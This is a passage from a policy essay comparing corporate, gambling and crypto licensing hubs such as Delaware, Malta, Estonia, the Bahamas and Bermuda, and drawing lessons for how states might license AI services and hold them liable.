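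Two economists at Charles River Associates found no such effect when they compared Delaware and other S&P 500 companies from SB21's introduction to its signing (*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Average returns were about the same, and Delaware companies with two share classes did no worse than the rest.

Khoo and Tallarita's study has the better design, because it covers more companies, allows for differences between them and looks closely at the date the news came out. The Charles River economists admit that their analysis lacks the usual controls, and its window of more than five weeks includes a lot of unrelated news. But the S&P 500 contains most of the market's value, so if its Delaware members didn't fall, $700 billion is probably too high. American shares also began a sharp fall that week, and anything that hit founder-controlled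 technology companies especially hard could look like an effect of the bill. SB 21 most likely cost investors in companies with powerful insiders some money, but nobody knows how much.

Delaware may not have needed to act so fast. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* argues from earlier episodes that a mass departure was less likely than the bill's supporters claimed. The governor's budget proposed to collect another $81 million from corporate charges in the next fiscal year, according to the State of Delaware's *Financial Overview*. Delaware tried to charge more while giving insiders more favourable law at the expense of people who mostly live elsewhere, whereas in the simple model a small state undercuts a large one on price.

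### What a share price leaves out

Share prices can discourage harmful charter law when investors understand the rule, bear its effects and can refuse to pay full price before the harm occurs, and when whoever chooses the law loses out if the price falls. New companies raising money meet these conditions fairly well. Listed companies controlled by a founder often fail the last condition, and Khoo and Tallarita found the largest losses among them.

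A lower share price doesn't compensate people outside the company for the harm its actions may cause them. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) finds virtually no scholarship on how the choice of state can help or deter companies that break the law, although corporate lawbreaking has led to mine explosions and aircraft crashes.

Charter law can indirectly affect whether companies harm the public. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the case. The bereaved families got nothing from the settlement, but the risk of such a suit gives directors a reason to ask about safety. A state that makes these suits nearly impossible removes that reason. Investors may not mind, since ignoring a safety rule can be profitable.

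AI products create both kinds of risk:

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss | Whether prices would reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a retailer poor sales forecasts | The customer | Mostly, because the retailer can compare products and switch |
| A founder sells the developer computing power at an inflated price | Investors | Yes when they buy shares, much less if the rules loosen later |
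| A medical chatbot misses a melanoma | The patient | Partly, because patients can't easily judge its accuracy |
| A fraudster uses a model to imitate a relative's voice | The person deceived | Only if the victim can sue or the scandal costs the developer sales |
| A model under test damages another firm's network | The other firm | Only if that firm can identify the developer and recover its losses |
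| A model helps someone start an epidemic | Potentially everyone | Barely, because the damage could far exceed what the developer can pay |

Liability law can turn an outsider's loss into an investor's loss, but only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a test with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but even if every victim could sue successfully, the shareholders' expected loss would be only $1 billion. If they expect the test to add $3 billion to the company's value, its share price should rise when it announces the test.

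Large funds that own shares in nearly every company would suffer from a disaster of that size, so they might have a reason to object, which they can do by voting or pressing the board. But selling the developer's shares wouldn't protect the rest of their holdings, so the developer's share price would still reflect very little of the danger.

A host jurisdiction that limits liability weakens the price signal further. To the extent that El Salvador's protection for research holds up in court, it removes even the $1 billion that would have made shareholders hesitate, so a developer's investors would have reason to welcome it.

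## Online gambling hubs and harm to customers abroad

Investors can pay less for a company's shares when a state weakens the law that protects shareholders. Someone in Vienna who loses a year's savings on an online slot machine licensed in Malta has no similar way to make Malta bear any of the loss. Gambling is therefore a closer precedent than corporate charters for AI services sold to the public across borders.

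A licensing hub is a small jurisdiction that licenses many firms whose customers mostly live elsewhere. A gambling hub gets the fees, tax and jobs, while addiction, fraud and unpaid winnings mostly hurt people in the countries where the players live.

### Two poker companies in 2011

In April 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of several online poker companies, and the companies had to close their American business. PokerStars, which held an Isle of Man licence, had kept its players' money in separate accounts and began repaying its American customers within weeks. Full Tilt Poker held a licence from Alderney, a Channel Island of about 2,000 people. The US Justice Department later found that Full Tilt owed players around the world about $390 million but had about $60 million in the bank. Alderney suspended Full Tilt's licence at the end of June, and many American players waited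 until 2014 for their money.

PokerStars and Full Tilt were both large companies, licensed by small islands that wanted a good reputation. PokerStars kept its customers' money in separate bank accounts, which protected them. Hardly any of Full Tilt's victims lived on Alderney, the island that had licensed it, so voters there had little reason to ask whether their regulator had checked the company's balances.

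### Four hubs

The Isle of Man still requires online gambling firms to have a substantial presence on the island. The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *Online Gambling Licence Licensing Requirements* calls for a Manx company with at least two resident directors and a resident official or operations manager. Player registration and the games must run on servers on the island, and players' money must be held in a separate account at a local bank unless the regulator agrees to an arrangement at least as safe. The commission may refuse a "brass plate" firm, one with an address on the island but no real activity there. Its reasons for these rules are the credibility of its regime and the economic benefit to the island.

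The rules on servers and bank accounts help players because they let the regulator inspect the systems and reach the money. The rules on directors and staff help the island at least as much as they help players. None of these rules does much for addicted players, since an operator can safeguard a player's deposits properly and still let the player gamble them all away.

Local presence doesn't guarantee good conduct either. King Gaming had a substantial office on the Isle of Man. In 2024 police investigating alleged fraud and money laundering raided the office, and the commission suspended the company's licences. In 2025 the commission fined another licensee, Celton Manx, about £3.9 million over its controls against money laundering.

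Gibraltar adopted a similar presence requirement much later. Its Gambling Act 2025 requires local staff, offices and infrastructure, and makes senior decision-makers pass personal vetting, according to the trade site iGaming Capital. The site reports that gambling makes up 20% of the territory's economy and provides more than 3,200 jobs. Andrew Lyman, who heads the regulator, accepts that stricter rules may drive some firms away, but expects them to be firms Gibraltar doesn't want.

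Malta is a much bigger hub. At the end of 2025 it had 302 licensed companies holding 311 licences, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *Annual Report 2025*. The industry generated €1,422 million, about 6.3% of the country's output, and supported around 19,150 jobs, directly or indirectly. The authority collected €82.4 million in fees, levies and tax. Malta therefore benefits from gambling mostly through jobs and business activity, and it would lose fairly little if it gave up the licence fees but kept the companies.

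The authority's enforcement looks light beside those sums. According to the Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes its 2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*, in 2025 it completed 15 full audits, suspended one licence, cancelled two, and issued 30 penalties worth €162,520 in total. The penalties averaged about €5,400 and together equalled 0.2% of what the authority collected from the industry. By comparison, in 2023 Britain's Gambling Commission made one Maltese company, Mr Green, pay £3.7 million for failing to protect British customers and to check for money laundering.

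Small fines don't prove that a regulator is lax, since a good regulator may prevent most offences. The Maltese authority also resolved 3,718 players' requests for help that year. But according to its annual report, it both regulates the industry and advises the government on the industry's long-term sustainability. These roles can conflict when a large employer treats foreign customers badly.

Curaçao, a Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, used to delegate the regulation of online gambling almost entirely to private companies. Under a 1993 law, the government licensed a handful of these companies, and these master licensees sold sub-licences to gambling sites. A player with a complaint about a site had to take it to a company that depended on the site's fees. No government office approved individual operators, and there was no reliable public count of them.

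A law that took effect in December 2024 ended this system. Operators now need a licence directly from the Curaçao Gaming Authority, which can vet their owners and revoke their licences. This puts a public body in charge for the first time, but the change is too recent to tell how often the authority will act against licensees.

### Malta's shield against foreign judgments

The Maltese dispute began over refunds to gamblers. Austria and Germany treat a gambling contract as void if the operator lacked local permission, so a player can sue to recover lost stakes without proving addiction or cheating. One Austrian lost nearly €63,000 to the gambling company Mr Green, according to iGaming Capital, and in 2021 an Austrian court ordered the company to return it. The order became final in April 2022, but Mr Green didn't pay.

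Courts in one EU country must normally enforce civil judgments from another without deciding the case again. In June 2023 Malta made an exception for its gambling companies. Article 56A of the Gaming Act, still widely known as Bill 55, requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if it upholds a claim against a Maltese licensee on the ground that the gambling service was illegal in another member state, and the service was lawful under Maltese law (*Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2026). An Austrian player can still sue and win in Austria, but cannot use the judgment to collect money held in Malta.

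Maltese courts have applied the policy. In February 2025, a judge blocked Austrian refund judgments against the companies behind PokerStars and Lottoland (Vixio, *Malta Court Rejects Austrian Player Refund Cases*). More recently, another judge used Article 56A to refuse recognition of an Austrian judgment (Mizzi, 2026, *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment*).

Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure* reports that the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta in June 2025. The Commission objects that Malta is undermining the mutual trust on which EU courts enforce each other's decisions. Malta's government replied that Article 56A only writes down a long-standing policy, according to MaltaToday's *Commission launches infringement proceedings over Malta's legal shielding of gaming companies*. In its *MGA Statement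 following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A*, the Malta Gaming Authority denies that the article is "a blanket ban" and relies on an EU rule that lets a court refuse a judgment contrary to its country's public policy.

That defence depends on a generous reading of EU law. Malta argues that its licensees have a right to sell across the Union, so an Austrian judgment that treats them as illegal must be wrong. In some industries, a firm licensed in one member of a group of states can sell in all of them, a right called passporting, but this doesn't apply to gambling in the EU. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advises the CJEU, pointed out in April 2026 that member states need not recognise each other's gambling licences. He called Article 56A manifestly incompatible with the rules on enforcing judgments and said its real purpose was to protect an industry Malta considers essential.

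The CJEU has not decided whether Article 56A is valid. The question reached it through Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company that finances players' claims, which had paid for a legal opinion that Maltese courts could not possibly apply the article. When they did, the company sued its legal adviser. The Maltese newspaper Illum explains that on 19 November 2026 the CJEU held the Austrian court's request inadmissible, because that court could decide whether the adviser had been careless without knowing whether the Maltese law was valid. *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that one Austrian lawyer spoke of rumours that the parties had invented the dispute to get a ruling. *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026) notes that the validity of Article 56A is now a matter for the Commission's case.

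Three other rulings in 2026 made the shield less useful without striking it down:

| Month | What the CJEU decided | Effect on a Maltese operator |
|---|---|---|
| January | Players can rely on their own country's law when they sue an unlicensed operator's directors | The people who ran the company may owe the money too |
| April | A state may ban games that Malta licenses, and players may reclaim their stakes | The Maltese licence is no defence to the claim |
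| May | Courts may take Article 56A into account when deciding whether to freeze an operator's accounts urgently | Money in other EU countries is easier to reach |

Mondaq summarises the January ruling, and the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026) covers the April one. The May ruling concerned the unpaid player in the Mr Green case, who had asked an Austrian court to freeze the company's accounts in Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden. Mr Green had already dropped its Austrian payment provider after earlier refund orders, and the player feared it would move its money to Malta. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-198/24* (2026), a court weighing that risk can consider both the company's past conduct and a law like Malta's. A law meant to keep creditors out can therefore help justify freezing the debtor's money elsewhere. Only an operator that keeps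 nearly all its assets in Malta gets the full benefit of Article 56A, which is difficult for a company with customers across Europe.

### Austria puts the refunds into its licence

Austria is now using a different kind of pressure, through a bill before its parliament that would replace the online monopoly with licences for several operators. A company that has served Austrians illegally could apply only if it had paid its overdue gambling taxes and every final judgment won by a player, and had stopped its illegal business while it waited. Freshfields explains that these conditions would cover the whole corporate group, so a company couldn't leave its debts in one subsidiary and apply through another.

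A Maltese court's refusal to enforce an Austrian judgment does little for a company that must pay the judgment to get an Austrian licence. For example, an operator that owes Austrian players €20 million will pay if it expects a licence to bring in €50 million of profit. If it expects only €10 million, it will stay out of Austria and keep Malta's protection. Making payment a condition of a licence therefore works best for states with valuable markets, and Austria's proposed terms would make its own market less valuable to operators. Illum reports a proposed 45% tax on operators' gross gambling revenue and a nine-month wait without Austrian customers. According to DLA Piper (2026), a June draft had set the wait at 18 months and also required that Austrian judgments be enforceable in the applicant's home jurisdiction.

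Malta delayed Austria's gambling bill by lodging a formal objection under the EU procedure for notifying technical rules, which barred Austria from adopting the law before 7 December (Tupikova (2026), in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*). A parliamentary committee approved the bill on 24 November, but no date for a full vote had been announced by then (Tupikova (2026), in *Austria Finance Committee Approves Gambling Reform Bill*).

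### Britain's 2014 law

Britain had earlier relied on the hubs' own regulators. From 2007 it let operators advertise to British customers if they held a licence from the European Economic Area, Gibraltar or a jurisdiction on an approved "white list", which included the Isle of Man and Alderney. In 2009 the British bookmakers William Hill and Ladbrokes moved online operations to Gibraltar, where they could serve the same customers and pay much less tax.

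The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 closed this route. Since November 2014, anyone offering online gambling to people in Britain has needed a British licence, wherever the company and its servers are. A month later Britain began taxing operators at 15% of their gross profits from British customers, so moving to Gibraltar no longer saved that tax. The rate for online casino games rose to 21% in 2019 and to 40% in April 2026.

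Gibraltar's operators challenged both changes in court and lost. In 2017 the CJEU treated gambling services sold from Gibraltar to Britain as trade inside a single member state, so EU free-movement rules did not protect them. Wery (2017) asked in *Jeux en ligne* whether operators would leave for Malta. Some business moved, especially as Brexit threatened access to the EU, but Gibraltar kept a large industry because it still had staff, offices and a low corporate tax.

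The pattern is similar in Malta, where the number of people who work for online licensees on business that Malta does not license rose from 2,885 in 2023 to 3,974 in 2025. The number working on Maltese-licensed online business rose much less in that time, from 9,609 to 10,115. A market state can take over supervision of its own players without destroying the hub's jobs, so the hub resists less than it would if each foreign licence closed an office in Malta.

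### Antigua's victory at the WTO

In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization about American laws that barred its online gambling companies from serving Americans.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the United States had promised, probably unintentionally, to open its market to gambling services from abroad. It accepted that protecting public morals could justify a ban on remote gambling. But an American statute appeared to let domestic companies, and not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races, so the United States had not shown that it applied its ban equally to both. In 2007 a WTO panel found that the United States had still not complied.

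Antigua had little to retaliate with, because tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans. So it asked for permission to suspend $3.4 billion a year of American intellectual property rights, for example by selling American films without paying the owners. The arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. The WTO formally authorised the retaliation in 2013, but Antigua is not publicly known to have used it, and the two governments never reached a settlement. The United States meanwhile began withdrawing its promise on gambling and negotiated compensation with other WTO members.

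Antigua obtained a favourable judgment and a right it didn't use, but its companies never regained lawful access to American players. A small host can win its legal case and still be unable to make a large market open.

### Reputation or market power

Defenders of hubs credit their reforms to competition for reputation. Sceptics credit the large markets that made hubs improve or bypassed them. The order of events helps to separate the two:

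| Hub and change | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Isle of Man protects players' money, by 2011 | Britain's white list had included the island since 2007 |
| Malta passes Article 56A, 2023 | Austrian and German players had been winning refunds |
| Curaçao abolishes master licences, 2024 | The Netherlands had tied pandemic aid in 2020 to better gambling supervision |
| Gibraltar requires local substance and vets managers, 2025 | Britain had licensed Gibraltar's operators directly for 11 years |

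The Isle of Man is the best evidence that concern for reputation can lead a gambling hub to protect customers abroad. Its protections for players' money were working three years before Britain required its own licence, and they covered players from many countries. But the island also had reason to worry about its place on Britain's white list, and Alderney was on the same list when Full Tilt failed.

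Curaçao is a counterexample. It kept its master licences for about three decades despite competition from better-regarded hubs. Operators that wanted a respected licence could go to Malta or Gibraltar, and those that wanted a cheap one went to Curaçao, so competition sorted firms between strict and lenient hubs without raising Curaçao's standards. Reform came after Curaçao needed something from the Netherlands.

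Gibraltar fits both accounts. iGaming Capital notes that Gibraltar's vetting of managers mirrors the British system, but the territory also wanted to restore its reputation after Brexit and after being on an EU money-laundering list.

Malta's law fits the reputation argument least well. When foreign customers began to win expensive claims, Malta made those claims harder to collect. This appealed to companies already there but doesn't seem to have attracted new ones. According to Business Now, Malta issued 46 new licences in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. It issued 19 in 2025. Some of the fall is probably due to the spread of local licensing, which the authority acknowledges in its annual report, because a Maltese licence now gives access to fewer markets.

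Large markets seem to have provided most of the pressure on gambling hubs to protect customers abroad. Reputation mattered mainly where a hub needed the good opinion of a market state, and it gave weak protection to players in countries that could not keep the operator out.

### What carries over to AI services

The 2014 law was effective because online casinos advertise, take card payments and want to keep their British customers. The same is true of an AI company that sells subscriptions in Britain, so Britain could require it to hold a British licence even if its only office were on the Isle of Man. Such a law would have much less effect on an operator that is willing to operate illegally, or on a free service running on a downloaded model.

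Refunds would be a poor substitute for a licence. The Austrian gambler lost money, the bank had a record of it, and a named company had received it. Suppose instead that someone in Graz pays €15 a month for an AI companion, withdraws from friends over a year and becomes seriously ill. If the contract is void because the company had no Austrian licence, the refund is €180. To recover anything for the illness, the user would have to show that the companion caused it, though they may have subscribed because they were already lonely. The company holds most of the conversation records and may have replaced the model several times since.

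Other harms are harder still to trace. A person who receives a convincing fake call imitating a relative has no contract with the AI company and may never learn which model produced the voice. A regulator in the market state can require companies to keep records and report serious complaints, which helps it notice patterns that no single victim could prove. The Manx rule on local servers serves a similar purpose for gambling, but it gives the host's regulator access, while people harmed by an AI service would mostly need their own country's regulator to have it.

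Article 56A also shows how a host may respond when foreign claims become expensive. El Salvador's protection for exported technology already has the same aim, and El Salvador is not bound by the EU's rules on enforcing judgments. A victim in Germany would have to look for the company's money in another country, as the player in the Mr Green case did. That would be realistic if the company were a frontier developer with European revenue, but would probably fail if it were a three-person firm whose only bank account was in El Salvador.

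A market state that licenses foreign AI companies should hold its domestic ones to the same rules, or it may give a host the same argument that Antigua won with over horse racing. It should also consider how to regulate suppliers. As more countries license gambling operators themselves, Malta has shifted towards licensing the companies that supply those operators with games, platforms and other services. Its business-to-business licences rose from 68 in 2018 to 171 in 2025, compared with 131 for companies serving players, according to SBC News' *MGA*. In AI, the supplier may be the frontier developer whose model runs inside hundreds of other companies' products, and El Salvador's registry exempts such suppliers. Britain requires its licensed gambling operators to use software only from suppliers it has also licensed.

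## Crypto hubs and the limits of a small regulator

A gambling regulator can check players' deposits by asking for a bank statement. Crypto exchanges, companies through which people buy, sell and store currencies such as bitcoin, are harder to check. Whoever holds the right digital keys can move customers' assets across the world in minutes, and one exchange may consist of dozens of companies in several countries. Malta, Estonia, the Bahamas and Bermuda began licensing these firms while most large states were still deciding how to regulate them.

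### Malta and the exchange it never licensed

Malta's parliament passed its "Blockchain Island" laws in July 2018. According to Finance Magnates, the laws required anyone raising money by selling new digital tokens to publish a white paper with prescribed contents, and a new authority would both promote and supervise the technology. Prime Minister Joseph Muscat expected the industry to be the main source of Malta's growth for four or five years. Binance, one of the world's largest exchanges, had announced in March that it would move there. By the end of April, Malta had handled more crypto trading than any other country.

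An exchange operating from Malta needed a licence from the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), and Binance is not publicly known to have ever held one. In February 2020, after a news report called the company "Malta-based", the MFSA said in its *Public Statement* (2020) that it had not authorised Binance and did not oversee it. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, responded that the company was "not headquartered or operated in Malta" and never had been (The Block's *Binance is ‘not authorised’ to operate in Malta* (2020)). The MFSA repeated its warning in July 2021, after a rise in complaints about unlicensed firms (Malta Business Weekly's *MFSA warning to the public regarding Binance*).

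Malta's written rules were fairly strict, and by late 2021 it had licensed only about a dozen crypto firms, when Estonia still had around 400. Malta's enforcement had a worse reputation, since an EU committee had found "general and systematic shortcomings" in its work against money laundering. But neither strict rules nor better enforcement would have helped Binance's customers much, because the company was never subject to either. For nearly two years, Binance and Malta, an EU member, benefited from their association with each other while no Maltese official supervised the exchange.

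### Estonia issues licences and takes them back

Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people, began licensing crypto firms in November 2017, earlier than almost any other country. It assigned this to its Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), an office that fights money laundering. The FIU's *A Survey of Service Providers of Virtual Currency* (2020) reports that the unit had no legal basis for refusing a firm with no real connection to Estonia. In principle, it could refuse a firm only if someone behind it had a criminal record.

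The unit's later study, the Estonian FIU's *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022), gives the counts by year:

| Period | New licences | Licences voided | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to December 2018 | 1,130 | 37 | 603 |
| 2019 | 1,305 | 97 | 1,234 |
| 2020 | 325 | 1,808 | 473 |
| 2021 | 86 | 329 | 381 |

The columns don't add up because most firms at first held two licences, one for exchanging currency and one for storing it, and the early figures in the last column appear to count firms rather than licences.

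By an unofficial count, about 55% of the world's crypto service providers were registered in Estonia in mid-2021, but few had much other presence there. Two-thirds of the licensed firms had first registered at one of four addresses in Tallinn, and most had two or fewer employees in the country. At the 15 largest, which handled €17.7 billion in about a year, about 0.6% of clients were known to live in Estonia. Nearly three-quarters of the active firms reported no suspicious transactions in 2021. Local agents nevertheless advertised the Estonian licence abroad as a mark of quality.

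Estonia hardly profited from undercutting its neighbours. Those 15 firms together paid it about €1 million in tax over 21 months. The unit concluded that the country was left mostly with a risk to its reputation.

Parliament tightened the law at the end of 2019, and the changes took effect in March 2020. Firms now needed a real place of business in Estonia, and the Estonian FIU could turn away people with a suspicious background. By the end of July it had voided 1,296 licences belonging to 705 firms. In September 2020 it thought the amendment had eased the problem of firms that operated only abroad. By January 2022 it had changed its mind, finding that many firms treated the new requirement as a formality and shared addresses and contact people. It wrote that supervision could be "practically impossible" when a firm's staff and victims were all abroad.

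A stricter law followed in March 2022. Fintech Baltic's *100 Active Authorisations in Estonia for Providing Virtual Asset Services* reports that 100 licences were left in May 2023, and that firms themselves had given up about half of the licences that ended. The number of licensed firms fell to 39 by May 2025, according to *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2025) by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's monitoring body. Estonian World's *The number of crypto companies in Estonia falls* puts the number at 32 by the end of March 2026.

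The operator of Zondacrypto, an exchange with many Polish customers, was among the firms that survived this purge. It had received its licence in October 2020, under the tighter rules. In April 2026 customers began reporting that they could not access their funds (Notes From Poland's *Polish prosecutors investigate crypto firm's links to conservative opposition politicians and organisations* (2026)). The unit barred the company from taking new money in May and revoked its licence in June. In August an Estonian court declared it bankrupt.

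Zondacrypto owed at least €431.9 million and had known assets of about €167,000, or 0.04% of its debts (Rzeczpospolita, *Zondacrypto była winna dłużnikom ponad 400 mln euro*, 2026). It may have been insolvent since late 2022, when it apparently lost access to a wallet holding about 4,500 bitcoins. Over the next three years it ran cryptocurrency courses for Polish police officers and prosecutors. Polish customers must claim their money from the bankruptcy trustee in Estonia, according to Polish prosecutors (Money.pl, *Decyzja sądu ws. Zondacrypto. Prokuratura kieruje klientów z roszczeniami*, 2026). By mid-September, 1,129 people had filed claims for about €23.5 million (Деловые ведомости, *Жертвы скандальной криптоплатформы потеряли от 13 евро до 1,2 млн*, 2026).

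The Estonian FIU's notice, *The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence* (2026), explains how a supervised exchange could have so little left. The unit mainly checked whether a company's documents met the law on money laundering. Estonia had cut the number of licensed firms by more than 95% from its peak, but it had not given the unit a mandate to check what mattered most to customers, which was whether their assets were safe or even existed.

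### FTX in the Bahamas

The Bahamas passed its Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act in 2020. FTX, then one of the world's largest exchanges, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau the following year, and the Securities Commission of The Bahamas registered a local subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets. The company's leaders lived and worked on the same small island as their regulator.

The commission supervised one company in a group of more than a hundred. The fraud ran through Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. Some customers had deposited money in American bank accounts that Alameda ran, and an exception hidden in FTX's software let Alameda borrow customers' assets almost without limit. An official who read the subsidiary's paperwork would have seen neither. The commission could have found the fraud only by examining the whole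 group's accounts and code and comparing what FTX owed its customers with what it held.

Regulators in larger countries missed the fraud too, as did FTX's investors and auditors, so it would be unfair to blame the failure on the size of the Bahamas. But the rules of one large country, Japan, did protect some customers. Exchanges there had to keep customers' assets separate and mostly offline, and customers of FTX's Japanese arm could withdraw their money from February 2023, years before most others received anything.

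Once the crisis was public, the Bahamian commission acted quickly. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November 2022. The next day an executive told the commission that customers' assets had gone to Alameda. On 10 November the commission froze the assets of FTX's Bahamian subsidiary and suspended its registration, a day before the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States. The commission then moved the crypto it could reach into wallets it controlled, while thieves were draining other FTX wallets. FTX briefly reopened withdrawals for Bahamian customers alone and attributed this to local regulation, but the commission denied having asked for it.

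Most customers eventually got back more than the official value of their claims. In February 2025 those owed up to $50,000 received about 119%, but the bankruptcy had fixed the claims at prices from November 2022. Someone who had left one bitcoin with FTX therefore had a claim of about $16,900 and received about $20,000, when a bitcoin cost around $95,000. The money came from the American bankruptcy, which had recovered assets and sold investments that had risen in value, including a stake in Anthropic that sold for more than $1.3 billion. Customers would have recovered less without those gains, so the size of the repayments is a poor measure of supervision in Nassau.

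The Bahamian government later said it had found no gap in its rules that, if closed, could have prevented the collapse. In 2024 it replaced the act with a stricter one.

### Bermuda's staged licence

Bermuda's Digital Asset Business Act of 2018 is the best designed of the four for anyone who wants small jurisdictions to serve as laboratories. It licenses firms in three stages, with wider permissions at each, and grants the full licence only to firms that have shown sound operations, compliance and risk control (*Bermuda Grants Highest-Tier Crypto Licences as AI Push Gains Momentum*, 2026).

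Suppose the regulator lets a new exchange take 100 customers with at most $1,000 each. If the founders steal everything, the customers lose at most $100,000. After six months in which the accounts match the assets, the regulator allows 5,000 customers with up to $5,000 each, and the most they can lose rises to $25 million. The regulator accepts a larger risk only once it has seen how the firm handles a smaller one, and it can refuse the next stage without closing a big company.

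Bermuda had more than 45 licensed digital-asset firms in May 2026, a much more manageable number to supervise than the more than 1,200 Estonia took on. One of them, STS Digital, had just received its full licence after passing through all three stages. Some companies seem to want this scrutiny. *Global regulatory hopscotch* (2025), by Walkers, a law firm that advises such companies, describes them as comparing hubs for credibility as well as speed, with Bermuda offering a "gold stamp". Walkers has an office in Bermuda, and it is writing about institutional clients, who care more about their reputation than a firm set up to cheat people would.

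Good conduct at a small scale is limited evidence of what comes later. BlockFi, an American crypto lender, ran much of its foreign business through a company with a Bermudian licence. That company failed with the rest of the group in November 2022 because BlockFi was heavily exposed to FTX and Alameda. A staged licence lets a regulator see whether a firm can look after its customers as it grows, but it cannot prevent losses on loans made elsewhere in the group. Zondacrypto may have been solvent for its first two years in Estonia, so a regulator has to keep checking a firm after granting it the full licence.

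The same design would suit an AI medical adviser, which could start with 100 patients under a doctor's supervision. It suits frontier models less well. Capping the number of customers limits how much money an exchange can lose, but a single user may be enough to do serious damage with a dangerous model.

### One weak check, 27 countries

Crypto licences in the EU, unlike gambling licences, now come with passporting under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), so a firm authorised in Malta can sell in Germany without German officials examining it again. The transition ended on 1 July 2026, and providers can no longer offer services in the EU without the new authorisation, according to CSSF's *MiCA* (2026), a notice from Luxembourg's financial regulator.

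This makes the least careful regulator unusually important. Suppose each of the 27 national regulators has a 90% chance of spotting an unsound applicant. If the firm could apply to all of them, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. One approval would let it serve customers in all 27 countries. Real firms can't make 27 applications, and regulators warn each other about unsound firms. But such a firm can choose where to apply, and its lawyers will know which regulator checks applicants least thoroughly.

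Zondacrypto apparently came close to getting a MiCA licence in Cyprus while insolvent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była o włos od przetrwania* (2026). Poland's financial regulator and internal security agency stopped this at the last moment, using information from prosecutors. So Poland, the country with the most victims, protected the other 26 EU member states, even though the decision formally belonged to Cyprus.

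### The review of Malta

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national regulators. In April 2025 it decided to examine how Malta had authorised one crypto firm, which its published findings do not name (Hogan Lovells). In July, ESMA reported that Malta fully met expectations on resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on authorisation (BusinessNow.mt). Malta had authorised the firm while several "material issues" remained unresolved.

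CoinGeek points out that the review found the MFSA had enough supervisors and a good level of expertise, although people had suspected a shortage of staff. In June, Reuters had quoted a senior official who wondered how so small a country could approve so many licences so quickly. The MFSA should have taken longer and been more thorough. A regulator has most influence over a firm before licensing it, and the reviewers could not tell why the MFSA hadn't used that influence to make the firm fix its main problems first (Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*).

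In its reply, the MFSA (2025) said it was "largely meeting expectations" and described Malta as a leading jurisdiction. That is a fair reading of two of the three ratings. The review also covered only one authorisation, so it can't show how often Malta made this mistake or whether others did worse. Sikder (2025) reports in *ESMA Reviews Malta's CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* that ESMA addressed recommendations to every national regulator and urged them to cooperate more on firms that work across borders. Still, a well-staffed office acted hastily in a country that wants the industry, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts, and more staff would not fix that.

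In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators jointly asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. The head of the French regulator said that France might refuse to honour a licence from another member state, although MiCA gives it limited power to do so. Malta's regulator opposed central supervision, which it thought would add bureaucracy. That December the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto service providers, not just the largest. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve such a change, and national regulators were still deciding licence applications in the summer of 2026.

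If a single EU supervisor replaced the national ones and was no better than they are, the unsound firm in the example would get one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. A mistake would still affect the whole EU, but the firm could no longer try one country after another until a regulator made one. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission already supervises general-purpose AI models. But where the Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk AI system, a certificate from one member state is valid in all of them, so the weakness that ESMA found in Malta could recur in these assessments.

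### What the hubs contributed

Malta's regulator calls its 2018 rules "similar to MiCA", and both do require sellers of new tokens to publish a white paper and service providers to get a licence. But the EU had long required companies that sell shares to publish a prospectus, so lawyers in Malta and Brussels could easily have adapted that model separately. When the Commission proposed MiCA in 2020, it treated differences between national crypto regimes mainly as a problem that a common law would solve. Malta's separate rules therefore added to the case for an EU law. They may also have supplied some of its content, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

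Estonia served mostly as a warning. MiCA requires firms to manage their business from within the EU, hold capital and keep customers' assets separate from their own. These duties cover both gaps in the Estonian system, shell companies and unchecked assets. It is unclear whether the drafters had Estonia in mind, but they could have read about the shell companies in detail, because the Estonian unit published figures on its own failures, which few hubs do. Estonian firms have also found the new standard hard to meet. The country's financial regulator took over supervision of new licences in January 2025, and when the deadline came 18 months later, one firm registered in Estonia had the EU licence and about ten were waiting (Деловые ведомости's *Новые правила поджимают* (2026)).

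Bermuda developed a method that others can copy, and Malta trained officials whose expertise ESMA praised. These benefits support the laboratory view up to a point. But regulators learned much of the rest through losses to customers of FTX and Zondacrypto, most of whom lived in other countries.

### What it takes to judge a frontier model

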